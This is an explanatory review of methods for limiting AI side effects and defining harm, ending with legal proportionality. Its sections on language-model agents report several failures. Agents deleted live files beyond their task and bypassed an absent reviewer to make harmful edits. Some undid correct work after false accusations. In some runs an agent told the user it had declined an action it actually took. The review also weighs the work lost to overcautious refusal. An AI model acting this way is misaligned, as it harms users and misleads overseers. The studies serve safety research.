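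Carey compared quantilizers with ordinary optimisers and with agents that imitated human players, in a driving task, a hopping task and a pinball game. The quantilizers did better than the optimisers in all three, because the optimisers exploited flaws in the score. The quantilizers clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. In pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

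## Can an AI system find out which effects people mind?

A neutral impact penalty discourages welcome changes along with harmful ones. Shah and colleagues illustrated this with a small grid world. A toy train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and Alice wants it to keep running. The robot's only task is to stand at a purple door, but it could also bring the train a battery. Under a penalty for departing from the starting state, or one based on relative reachability, the robot lets the train stop because using up a battery is irreversible.

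To do better, the robot needs information about what people want. It could look for clues in the house when it arrives, or ask. Alternatively, its designers could put other people's welfare into the objective, or penalise only effects that leave somebody worse off.

### Reading preferences from the state of the world

People have usually arranged a house to suit themselves before a robot starts work, so an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room is evidence that somebody took care not to break it.

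Suppose a careless person has a 25% chance of breaking the vase each time they cross the room, and a careful person has a 1% chance. After one crossing, an intact vase is only 1.3 times as likely if Alice is careful as if she is careless. After ten crossings, it is 16 times as likely (0.99¹⁰ / 0.75¹⁰).

Shah and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole reward functions:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ)

Here s₀ is the state the robot finds, and θ is a candidate for Alice's reward function. The sum runs over every past sequence of states and actions, τ, that ends in s₀. The algorithm searches for the θ that best explains s₀. It assumes that Alice nearly always takes an action that is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one its designer specified and plans to maximize the total.

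Some preferences have no visible effect on the environment. In Shah and colleagues' room, the carpet looks the same whether or not Alice walks on it, so the robot learns little about her preferences regarding carpets. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the opposite case, a pristine carpet that people must have deliberately walked around.

The table shows which methods produced the behaviour Alice wanted.

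| World | Specified reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's usual route | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to harvest, with no reward specified | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, and the designer rewards this | Yes | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Yes |
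| Train needs a battery, and the designer forgets this | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the second world, the penalty for any change made the robot break the train immediately, so that the train's position would stop changing. In the apple world, the robot saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted them picked, and kept picking. Such inferences may not always be welcome, since a robot could pursue a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

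The method failed on the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so its survival was no evidence of whether she cared. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, so it avoided the vase.

In these tests, the robot had a complete model of its world and a hand-written list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned versions and reproduced a specific skill in simulated robots from a single state. However, that state came from a policy that was already optimal for the skill, and the state of a real house is much less clear evidence of what its occupants want.

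A more basic objection is that the world suits some people better than others. If a building has steps at every entrance, the robot might infer that nobody wants a ramp, even though the people who need one could not get in to ask for it. The model contains only Alice, so in a shared place the robot would tend to learn the preferences of whoever had the most control. It can also miss things that everyone values but nobody arranged, such as oxygen in the atmosphere, an example given by Shah and colleagues.

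They suggest that a robot could use its inferences to spot conflicts with its instructions, and then ask Alice about them. This seems safer than treating what the robot infers from the state of the house as final.

### Asking which things may change

Asking about everything would exhaust the user, so the robot must choose its questions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a house into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The robot leaves every feature it is unsure about alone until the user gives permission to change it.

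In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some of those also require moving one of two boxes, which might contain something fragile. The robot works out the best plan for each combination of permissions, and asks only about features that at least one of these plans would change. It doesn't ask about a third box or another door, because none of these plans touches them.

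If the robot can ask only once, about a limited number of features, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose it knows a safe route of 20 steps. Crossing the carpet would take 10 steps and going through the door would take 14, but it may ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids the carpet but would have allowed the door. The robot then takes 20 steps instead of 14, a regret of 6. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user forbids the door but would have allowed the carpet. The regret is then 10, so the robot asks about the carpet.

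Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm always found the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Its advantage over a faster, greedy method was greatest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions did well. The trials measured regret and computing time, so they don't provide an error rate for real users.

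*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, describes a method for a robot that has no plan it knows to be safe. The robot tries to ask about as few features as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists. If none exists, it stops work. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this unsuitable for jobs where some harm is unavoidable and the robot should reduce it but still finish.

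A robot can also learn from people's reactions to what it does, which is how the agents in the slack method learned their penalties. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that such feedback takes a lot of work to collect and may be late or biased, and that the robot may represent the world differently from its user. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proposes reducing the burden by varying the kind of question the robot asks. The robot might ask a person to approve an action, choose the safer of two, correct a mistake or give a demonstration. It considers how much each format has taught it, how much effort the format requires and how likely the person is to reply. It also asks more often in the kinds of situation where earlier answers contradicted its predictions.

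In four simulated tasks, this method caused about as much harm as the alternatives, or less. But in the vase task it raised the average cost of reaching the goal from 36 to 63, compared with 54.5 for an agent that knew the true penalties. The robot needed the least feedback when it learned from corrections, though somebody had to watch it constantly. Some feedback formats also introduce errors. For example, a person who has to choose between two equally harmful actions picks one at random, and the robot records it as acceptable.

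The simulated people in that study answered immediately and accurately, but real people get tired or go out. The result then depends on how the robot treats an unanswered question. Under the 2024 method, the robot initially treats every action as harmless, so without an answer it is free to break the vase. Zhang and colleagues' robot leaves the vase alone, even if that means taking a slower route or not finishing the job. Their rule therefore works well when users are absent, but it doesn't protect against careless answers. If a tired user wrongly says yes 2% of the time, and the robot asks about 50 things the user would mind, the chance of at least one mistaken permission is 64%.

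With either method, the system also consults only the user, who may not mind effects that bother other people. Alice may be happy for the robot to leave a shared hallway door open, even if her neighbour's cat then gets out.

### Counting other people in the objective

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, address this by giving the agent a reward for how well other people can do after it has finished, whereas AUP considers only the agent's own abilities. Leaving out the discount factor, the agent maximises

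task reward + Σ αᵢ · Vᵢ(s′)

Here s′ is the state the agent leaves behind, and Vᵢ is the return that person i can expect from that state. The "caring coefficient" αᵢ sets how much weight that person gets.

Even a small coefficient can make a large difference. In one test, two agents shared the only key to a workshop. With a coefficient of zero, the first agent kept the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. Returning the key would have lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return it. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent let the second go first, which only changed who had to wait and left the combined score at −58.

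An AI system can combine everyone's prospects in ways other than adding them up, and the choice of rule determines who bears the harm. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with agents who all want to play with a doll. In a simplified version, a robot decides where to leave the doll for three children, and the table shows how many steps each child must walk to reach it.

| Where the doll goes | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Longest walk | Total with no credit for improvements |
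|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Near Ana and Ben | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 22 |
| In the middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 19 |

A robot that minimises the total puts the doll near Ana and Ben, and Chloe's walk grows from 2 steps to 8. One that minimises the longest walk puts it in the middle, which also leaves Chloe worse off. In the last column, an improvement counts as no better than the starting position, so the robot leaves the doll where it is, which protects Chloe but also preserves an arrangement that already favoured her.

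Weights can also change the result. If Chloe's steps count double, leaving the doll where it is has the lowest total, 18, compared with 20 for each of the other places. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) suggest giving larger weights to people with worse prospects.

Large coefficients can be wasteful. In another example from the 2021 paper, a neighbour loses 20 points if anyone walks through her garden. With a coefficient of 0 for her, the agent cuts through the garden, and with a coefficient of 1 it goes round. With a coefficient of 10, her loss counts as 200 in the agent's objective, so the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the long way. The agent loses more points by building the fence than the fence saves the neighbour.

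One objection is that nobody knows how to put different people's values on one scale. If Ben scores every inconvenience ten times as heavily as Ana does, the total will favour Ben. Alamdari and colleagues say the coefficients could correct for this, but admit that the right ones may be hard to find. They also describe a version that rewards the agent for leaving people able to start the activities they are likely to attempt. This avoids comparing how strongly people feel, but it treats losing a hobby like losing a livelihood if people are equally likely to attempt either. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) takes a similar approach.

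The method can include people nobody has asked, because designers can estimate their values from observation, simulation or surveys. But anyone missing from the estimates has a weight of zero, like any other omitted attribute. A malicious designer could also give someone a negative weight, which would reward the agent for making that person worse off.

### Harm compared with a default action

All of these methods judge an action by the state it leads to. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that people also care about how a bad outcome came about. They define harm as how much worse off a person is than they would have been if the agent had taken some default action.

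Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Doctors can choose between two treatments, and the default is no treatment.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Cures 60%, does nothing for 40% | Cures 80%, kills 20% |
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

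Half of the patients whom Treatment 1 fails to cure survive anyway, which brings its survival rate up to 80%. An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between the treatments, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues capture this preference by subtracting a penalty for harm:

adjusted value = U − λ · max(0, U_default − U)

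U is how well off the patient is, and U_default is how well off they would have been under the default action. If survival is worth 1 and λ is 1, the expected value is 0.8 for Treatment 1 and 0.7 for Treatment 2. Unlike an impact penalty, this penalty does not apply to changes that leave the patient better off.

They also applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from clinical trials. Compared with the dose that best reduced symptoms, a somewhat lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the benefit by only 2%. Harm here meant worse symptoms than with no drug, so the calculation did not cover the drug's other harmful effects.

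Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so the survival rates alone are consistent with a harm of anywhere from 0% to 20% for either treatment. To get the figures in the table, the agent needs a causal model of how the disease and the treatments work. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent can't safely do without such a model. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any objective based only on actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment, even if the agent retrains there. The proof doesn't establish how likely such a change is.

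People may also disagree about the default. Suppose a patient goes untreated. If a passer-by failed to treat them, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is zero. If a doctor whose guidelines required Treatment 1 failed to treat them, the default is that treatment, and the expected harm is 0.3, because the treatment would have saved 30% of patients. The physical effects are the same in both cases, so the difference in harm comes entirely from a prior judgement about duty. The choice of default can also hide an existing wrong. If a factory already pollutes a river and the default is to carry on, an AI system that keeps the factory running does no harm by this definition.

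Richens and colleagues regard choosing the default explicitly as an advantage. A treatment's effectiveness also can't be judged without a stated comparison, and people who disagree about a stated default at least know what they disagree about. But Richens and colleagues' definition leaves the choice to whoever applies it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise leaves designers to choose the reference action.

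Agreeing on a default does not settle every case. Suppose Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. Bob is better off than if Alice had done nothing, yet most people would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues can get that answer by holding Eve's behaviour fixed in the comparison. But if Alice shoots Bob only to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve, the same adjustment still counts the shot as harmful. The two cases have the same causal structure, so someone has to decide which comparison matters in each.

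Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a rival definition of harm that replaces the default action with a default level of welfare. Under this definition, an action is harmful if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better one. Richens and colleagues object by describing an officer who leaves a drowning soldier in a river, where an enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried to rescue him, a second sniper would have shot the soldier. On their reading, the rival definition makes the officer responsible for a death that no rescue could have prevented.

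## Do language-model agents cause side effects, and what reduces them?

Language-model agents act by calling tools, which let them run commands, edit files, send messages and make payments. In September 2026, a developer reported in a Reddit post that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* noted that the post is no longer online. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that William Baude of the University of Chicago had asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

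Accidents like these can come from indifference, if the instruction gave the files no weight. They can also come from the agent being wrong about what it was deleting, or from permissions that let it delete more than the job required. These causes can combine, and each needs a different remedy.

### What went wrong in the two cases

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) gives the fullest account of the first case. The developer had told the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test area that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. During the cleanup, the agent followed the junctions to the live project and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which should have been deleted.

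The agent made a factual mistake. Indifference is a poor explanation, because the instruction explicitly protected the originals. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez, the agent had written the cleanup script itself, and the script did not recognise the links. An agent with perfect knowledge and the same instructions would have spared the files, so under the narrower definition this was not a side effect of the objective. The agent could delete the live files only because it had write access outside the test area. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the project's version history was also unrecoverable, and that Reddit users criticised the lack of a remote backup.

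Baude's case is harder to diagnose. Renumbering pages does not require deleting a syllabus, so the agent's permissions were broader than the task required. The agent apologised for its "carelessness", but a model's after-the-fact explanation of an error is weak evidence of the cause. Indifference is also possible, since a request about page numbers doesn't mention keeping the notes. The files were still in Dropbox, so Baude's loss was temporary.

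Two Tom's Hardware articles from August describe similar accidents. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook a home directory for a temporary backup. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a clash between variables caused the deletion. Such stories can't establish how often agents do damage, because people don't report the deletions that go well. To measure that rate, researchers have to run agents through many tasks under controlled conditions.

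### Knowing when not to act

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should stop, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a contradictory instruction or a missing tool, which means the agent should refuse or ask a question instead. The agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and random guessing has an expected score of at most 25%.

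The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. Agents went ahead with 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but held back on only 59.1% of those they should have declined. They were no more careful when a mistake would change something. Among the tasks they should have declined, they held back on 58.5% of those that involved an action such as sending an email, compared with 61.8% of those that asked only for information.

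In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had declined. This is rare, but the user would have no reason to check for damage.

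Among tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, the agent had already seen the warning in a tool's output in 74% of failures. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation for such failures inside three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model workplace scenarios with a policy and asked it either to judge a proposed action or to choose the next one. The models sometimes correctly judged that the policy forbade an action but still preferred to take it.

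A simple classifier could still detect the unsafe cases from the model's internal activity at the moment of choice. Chen and colleagues then altered that activity to push the model's judgement towards "block". This shifted the judgement, but it changed the preference for the action only 1–4% as much as a change aimed directly at the choice. They measured the probabilities the models gave to each action and did not observe agents acting. If the result holds for larger models, training an agent to recognise harm may do little to stop it from causing harm.

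### Undoing correct work after a false accusation

An agent can also damage work it has already done correctly. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 365 tasks in which a person or project document blamed correct work for a later fault. The evidence needed to settle the question was on a system the agent couldn't access, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for that evidence.

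In one task, an infrastructure lead wrongly blamed an approved certificate setting for a problem with a website. There was no replacement certificate, so removing the setting would cut off the site's encrypted connections. Three models kept the setting and asked the provider to check. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the constraints but removed the setting anyway.

Mao and colleagues measured damage by replaying later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to a website, and counting failures. Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs with damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%. Finding the supporting evidence helped but did not always prevent damage. Claude Sonnet 5 made full use of the evidence in 93% of runs and still damaged the work in 8% of those.

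The software around the model also mattered. Grok 4.5 did damage in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another program for running coding agents, so a rate measured in one program may not carry over to another. These rates also do not measure how often agents undo good work in ordinary use, because every task contained a false accusation that the agent could not check.

### Favours that harm an absent team

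*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) describes the 2026 test closest to the vase problem. Two agents share a code repository, and each owns some of the files. They have separate tasks and no common reward. An agent that needs a change in the other's file must go through a reviewer, who approves only safe changes. After two warm-up tasks the reviewer becomes unavailable, but the file's owner can still bypass the review and make the change as a favour. The researchers never tell the owner to help, but the other agent asked it directly for help in about 44% of tasks.

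In some tasks, the obvious change breaks a service that belongs to a third team. That team is absent, and neither agent's score counts its losses, so its service is an omitted attribute. Each of these tasks also has a safe alternative.

The researchers ran 400 sequences of tasks with four models. The models did at least one favour in 58.8% of the sequences, and 43.7% of the favours in the risky tasks harmed the absent team. At most 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours did harm, while the rates for the other three models ranged from 25% to 75.2%, depending on the model and the warm-up tasks. All four models could have chosen the safe alternative, so the large gap suggests that the harm came from how the models carried out the favours.

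Favours also appeared in 95% of sequences on a second benchmark, which uses feature requests from real software projects, but the researchers did not measure harm to other teams there.

### Penalising harm, or reporting it

Choudhury and colleagues then tried two ways to make the favours safer, using only GPT-6 Luna and risky tasks. The first was a penalty for harming the absent team. Unlike relative reachability or attainable utility preservation (AUP), this penalty applies to one known kind of harm, so someone must first write tests that detect it. The second was feedback after each round. If anything had failed, a basic report listed the edited files, and a more detailed one identified the change responsible.

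The penalty cut the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks with a favour from 77.5% to 70.5%. The table shows the published percentages as numbers of tasks, out of 200 for each remedy.

| Remedy | Tasks with a favour | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | Tasks completed by the agent that needed help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 68 | 87 | 155 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 | 141 |
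| Basic report | 165 | 42 | 123 | 166 |
| Detailed report | 174 | 36 | 138 | 167 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, and harmless ones became more common, so the agents were not simply helping less. The detailed report prevented harm almost as well, and agents finished more tasks with it. However, a report arrives only after something has broken, which is tolerable for a failed software test but would be too late for a payment or a published secret.

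Choudhury and colleagues also tested plain instructions, this time on a mix of risky and safe tasks. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer cut favours from 86% of tasks to 61%, but the share that did harm stayed at about 44%, because the owners could still see the requests in a shared chat and acted on them without being asked. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required stopped the favours completely.

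### Requiring evidence or confirmation

Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards against false accusations, using GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four agent programs. Without a safeguard, the agents damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs.

The first safeguard was a written rule that the agent had to present new, independently checkable evidence from the workspace before undoing verified work. This reduced the rate to 13.2%. The second was a gate in the surrounding software that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. It reduced the rate to 11.9%, a cut of about 72%. A third version turned the gate on only when the recent conversation looked like a false confession or a failure to use evidence, and reduced the rate to 10.8%.

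The written rule did nearly as well as the gates, and it was better at stopping agents from accepting blame. But a rule works only if it influences the model's choice, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a model may judge a situation correctly without acting on that judgement. A gate can stop the action even after the agent has accepted the accusation.

None of these tests included a justified accusation. In every task the decisive facts were outside the workspace, so a rule requiring evidence from inside it would normally lead the agent to leave the work alone. If the certificate really had been faulty, and only the provider's dashboard showed this, the same rule would have delayed the repair. The gates let the agent proceed if the user confirms a second time, which works as long as the user knows whether the accusation is true.

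### Labels for actions that can be undone

A confirmation gate needs a way to identify actions that are hard to undo. *Can You Undo It?* proposes five labels, R0 to R4, and applies them to 536 tools. R0 covers calls that only read information. R1 means that the previous state can be restored exactly, and R2 means that it can be restored with a limited difference that the user accepts. R4 covers anything sent to outsiders, because they may read a message before it is deleted. Unrecognised calls also default to R4. The gate normally requires approval at R2 and above.

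An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if it has a complete record of that state, it has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup provides the record but doesn't meet the other two conditions.

Undoing an action can have side effects. In one experiment, restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits that somebody had made after the agent's change. Merging the file versions preserved the later edits when they were in a separate paragraph, but left the conflict unresolved when the edits overlapped. In another experiment, the agent had created a database table and a later user had added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but destroyed the new row. Using the starting state as a baseline causes a similar problem, because it also ignores what other people have done in the meantime.

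To estimate how often the gate would interrupt people, the researchers replayed 1,209 harmless runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. The labels did not reduce interruptions, since a much simpler gate that distinguishes only between reading and writing would have asked 1,895 times.

The labelled gate flagged all 29 runs in which an attacker had manipulated the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action, while the simpler gate flagged 18. The labelled gate caught the other 11 only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. Nobody reran the agents with the gate in place, so the replay does not show how much harm the gate would prevent.

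The labels are also uncertain. One of the paper's coauthors reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and agreed with the original label in 75 cases. In 67 of the others, the reviewer chose a higher level, meaning a less reversible one.

### Training agents on what their tools do

*Small agents should know what their tools do* tries to build caution into the model. Each tool in its simulated office is labeled as computing something, reading data, making a correctable change or doing something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients may already have read it. The agent must get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action.

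A model with four billion parameters made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. Training it on examples of correct behaviour eliminated these calls and raised its success rate from 53% to 99%.

They then tested the model in a simulated online shop whose tools it had never seen. Its success rate rose from 74% to 83%, but unconfirmed irreversible calls also rose, from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. Some of these calls were purchases. The model had probably learned to ask before using particular office tools, but not before irreversible actions in general. When the researchers added each tool's effect to its description and varied the tool names in training, the number of these calls fell only to 19, a drop that could be due to chance.

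Three other small models showed the same pattern. After training, their unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6, and from 2 to 39. Some of the increase may reflect greater activity, since one of these models had hardly used the tools before training. Even so, a user would find the trained agent more capable but less likely to ask for confirmation when using unfamiliar tools.

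### Prompts and reminders

Prompting a model to write its own safety constraints requires no training. In *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes three to five constraints for the task, such as "do not delete protected files". It then generates several candidate plans, combines and rewrites them, and chooses one that balances safety with effectiveness. If every plan breaks the constraints, the model stops.

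In simulated tool-use tasks, GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 22.22% to 6.99%, and its average helpfulness score fell from 7.57 to 7.28. An earlier defence, Self Defense, reached the same 6.99% but scored only 4.17 for helpfulness. These figures warrant caution because GPT-4 also judged which behaviour was unsafe, all the models tested are now old, and the paper reports two different rates for its method on GPT-3.5, 6.99% and 2.08%.

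The placement of a reminder can matter as much as its content. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests this in a fictional setting where even reading has side effects. An agent can read records and then travel back in time to change something, but whatever it has read must stay true. In one story, a troupe can perform only if a dragon head was loaded onto its van. If the agent sees a photo showing that the head never left the hall, it can no longer go back and load it. Looking at the photo first lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

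Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of runs, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%. When one sentence was added to the rules warning that reading a record can make some changes impossible, the models made between a third and a half fewer of these mistakes. When the same warning was attached to every record, the rates fell to 1%, 6% and 3%. The models still had to work out which record was harmful, because the warning was the same on all of them.

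The setting is artificial, but some real observations also have consequences. Opening a message may send a read receipt, and a laboratory test can use up the only sample. Neither kind of warning helped GPT-4o mini, an older model. This result is consistent with the weak effect of tool descriptions on the small model in the simulated shop, and suggests that reminders help only models that can already reason through the consequences.

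### The cost of caution

More cautious agents leave more work unfinished. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on pairs of tasks but failed in different ways. Claude held back correctly in 79.0% of the tasks it should have declined and went ahead correctly in 76.5% of those it should have carried out, compared with 65.4% and 90.5% for Gemini.

Which of the two is better depends on how often tasks call for restraint. Suppose an agent takes a wrong action whenever it fails to hold back, and leaves a task unfinished whenever it fails to go ahead. If half of all tasks should be declined, Claude is the better choice as long as a wrong action is slightly worse than an unfinished task. If only one task in 100 should be declined, a wrong action has to be about 100 times as bad before Claude's caution is worth the lost work. A benchmark with equal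 numbers of tasks to decline and tasks to complete therefore understates how much work is lost to caution in routine jobs. It may also understate the benefit of caution in jobs where a single mistake could be disastrous.

Some of the most effective remedies also reduced task success the most. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents to edit only what their own task required, the agent that needed a change completed none of its tasks while the reviewer was away. In the simulated shop, further training that contrasted good actions with bad ones cut unconfirmed irreversible calls from 24 to 5, but the model's success rate was 67%, compared with 84% for a model given the same amount of extra training on good examples alone. Another small model, which had learned from office tasks to decline when it lacked the right tool, almost stopped using tools in the shop and completed only 17% of the tasks.

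Confirmation gates take up the user's attention instead. In the replay of harmless runs, only 119 of the 1,209 would have finished successfully without a request for approval. People who approve routine actions all day are likely to read the requests less carefully, which makes them more likely to approve a harmful action. Narrower permissions and separate backups can reduce the number of requests without making the agent refuse more work. They would have prevented or repaired much of the damage in the two deletion cases, but backups can't recall a sent email or a leaked document.

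## What does proportionality require in law and ethics?

Police officers and legislators also have to decide how much harm a task justifies, and many courts review their decisions under the principle of proportionality. Courts start from a series of tests rather than the number that designers start from when they set an artificial agent's penalty, budget or slack. A measure that interferes with someone's rights has to pass every test.

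### Hidden microphones and a serial killer

Thomsen (2019), in *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, imagines police hunting a serial killer. They ask a court for permission to hide cameras and microphones in all the city's public spaces.

The court first asks whether the aim is legitimate. Stopping a murderer would qualify, but monitoring an officer's former partner would not. The court then applies a three-part test. Suitability means that the measure would help achieve the aim. If the killer had already left the city, the microphones would record everyone's conversations without helping to stop the killer. Necessity means that no other available measure would achieve the aim as well with less harm. Balancing means that the benefit justifies the remaining harm.

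In Thomsen's example, the court refuses to let the police bug the city because they have already narrowed the search to a handful of suspects. Following those suspects would identify the killer, so the bugging is unnecessary, even if preventing more murders could in principle justify it.

The necessity test compares the available measures with one another, so the least harmful one that works always passes. The balancing test can forbid even that measure. Suppose the police could catch a shoplifter only by using microphones to record a whole city. The recording would be suitable and necessary, but it would be excessive for stopping petty theft, so the police would have to leave the thief uncaught.

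Balancing also has to deal with a gap in the necessity test. Petersen (2020), in *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality*, explains that a law fails this test in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court only if a milder alternative would be equally effective. The microphones could pass if following the suspects were even slightly less likely to succeed than bugging the city. The Israeli judge Aharon Barak, quoted by Sartor (2018) in *A quantitative approach to proportionality*, therefore compares the marginal benefit to security with the marginal harm to the right. Under his approach, the police would have to justify the microphones by the small extra chance of an arrest, not by the whole value of stopping a murderer.

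### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy has given the best-known account of balancing. His basic rule is that the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, turns the rule into a formula, which is easier to read with A for abstract weight:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

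The terms on top belong to the right that the measure restricts, here privacy, and those below to the aim it serves, here public safety. I₁ is how severely the measure interferes with privacy, and I₂ is how severely safety would suffer without the measure. Each is rated light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). A is the abstract weight of a principle, meaning its importance apart from the case, on the same scale. Life, for instance, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side, which is 1 if they are reliable, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false.

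If W is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If W is below 1, the measure passes. If W is exactly 1, the two sides are tied, and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

Suppose the police follow their suspects in public. This interferes moderately with the suspects' privacy (2), and it certainly will (1). Without it the killer may strike again, which is serious (4), and the evidence behind the shortlist is reliable (1). If both principles have an abstract weight of 2, then

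W = (2 × 2 × 1) / (4 × 2 × 1) = 0.5

and the measure passes. Now suppose the shortlist rests on an anonymous tip that is merely not evidently false. Only R₂ changes, from 1 to ¼, but W rises to 4/2, or 2, and the measure fails. With plausible evidence, W would be exactly 1.

Abstract weights can also change the result. If the court gave life a weight of 4 and left privacy at 2, following people because of the anonymous tip would produce a tie instead of a failure.

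We can also use the formula to infer a grade that a court left unstated. When the German court upheld the ban on cannabis, it accepted that the legislature's evidence was only plausible. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the denominator could be no more than 4 × ½, or 2. Alexy concludes that the court must have regarded the ban as at most a moderate interference with liberty.

Alexy calls these numbers an illustration and says that the real premises are judgments about how serious an interference is or how good the evidence is. The formula is mainly useful for showing where people disagree, because anyone who rejects the result has to say which grade is wrong.

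### Reasoning with rough magnitudes

Sartor thinks that people can weigh values without assigning them numbers. Someone can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either, and experiments suggest that many animals also add and compare rough quantities. Sartor argues that people use the same ability when they judge that a law takes away a lot of privacy for a little security.

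In this account, a person estimates how far a measure raises or lowers each value, as a share of the highest realistically achievable level. They then judge how much good or harm that change does and multiply it by the value's importance. A measure is balanced if its total is no worse than that of doing nothing. With one value on each side, this amounts to Alexy's comparison of losses with gains.

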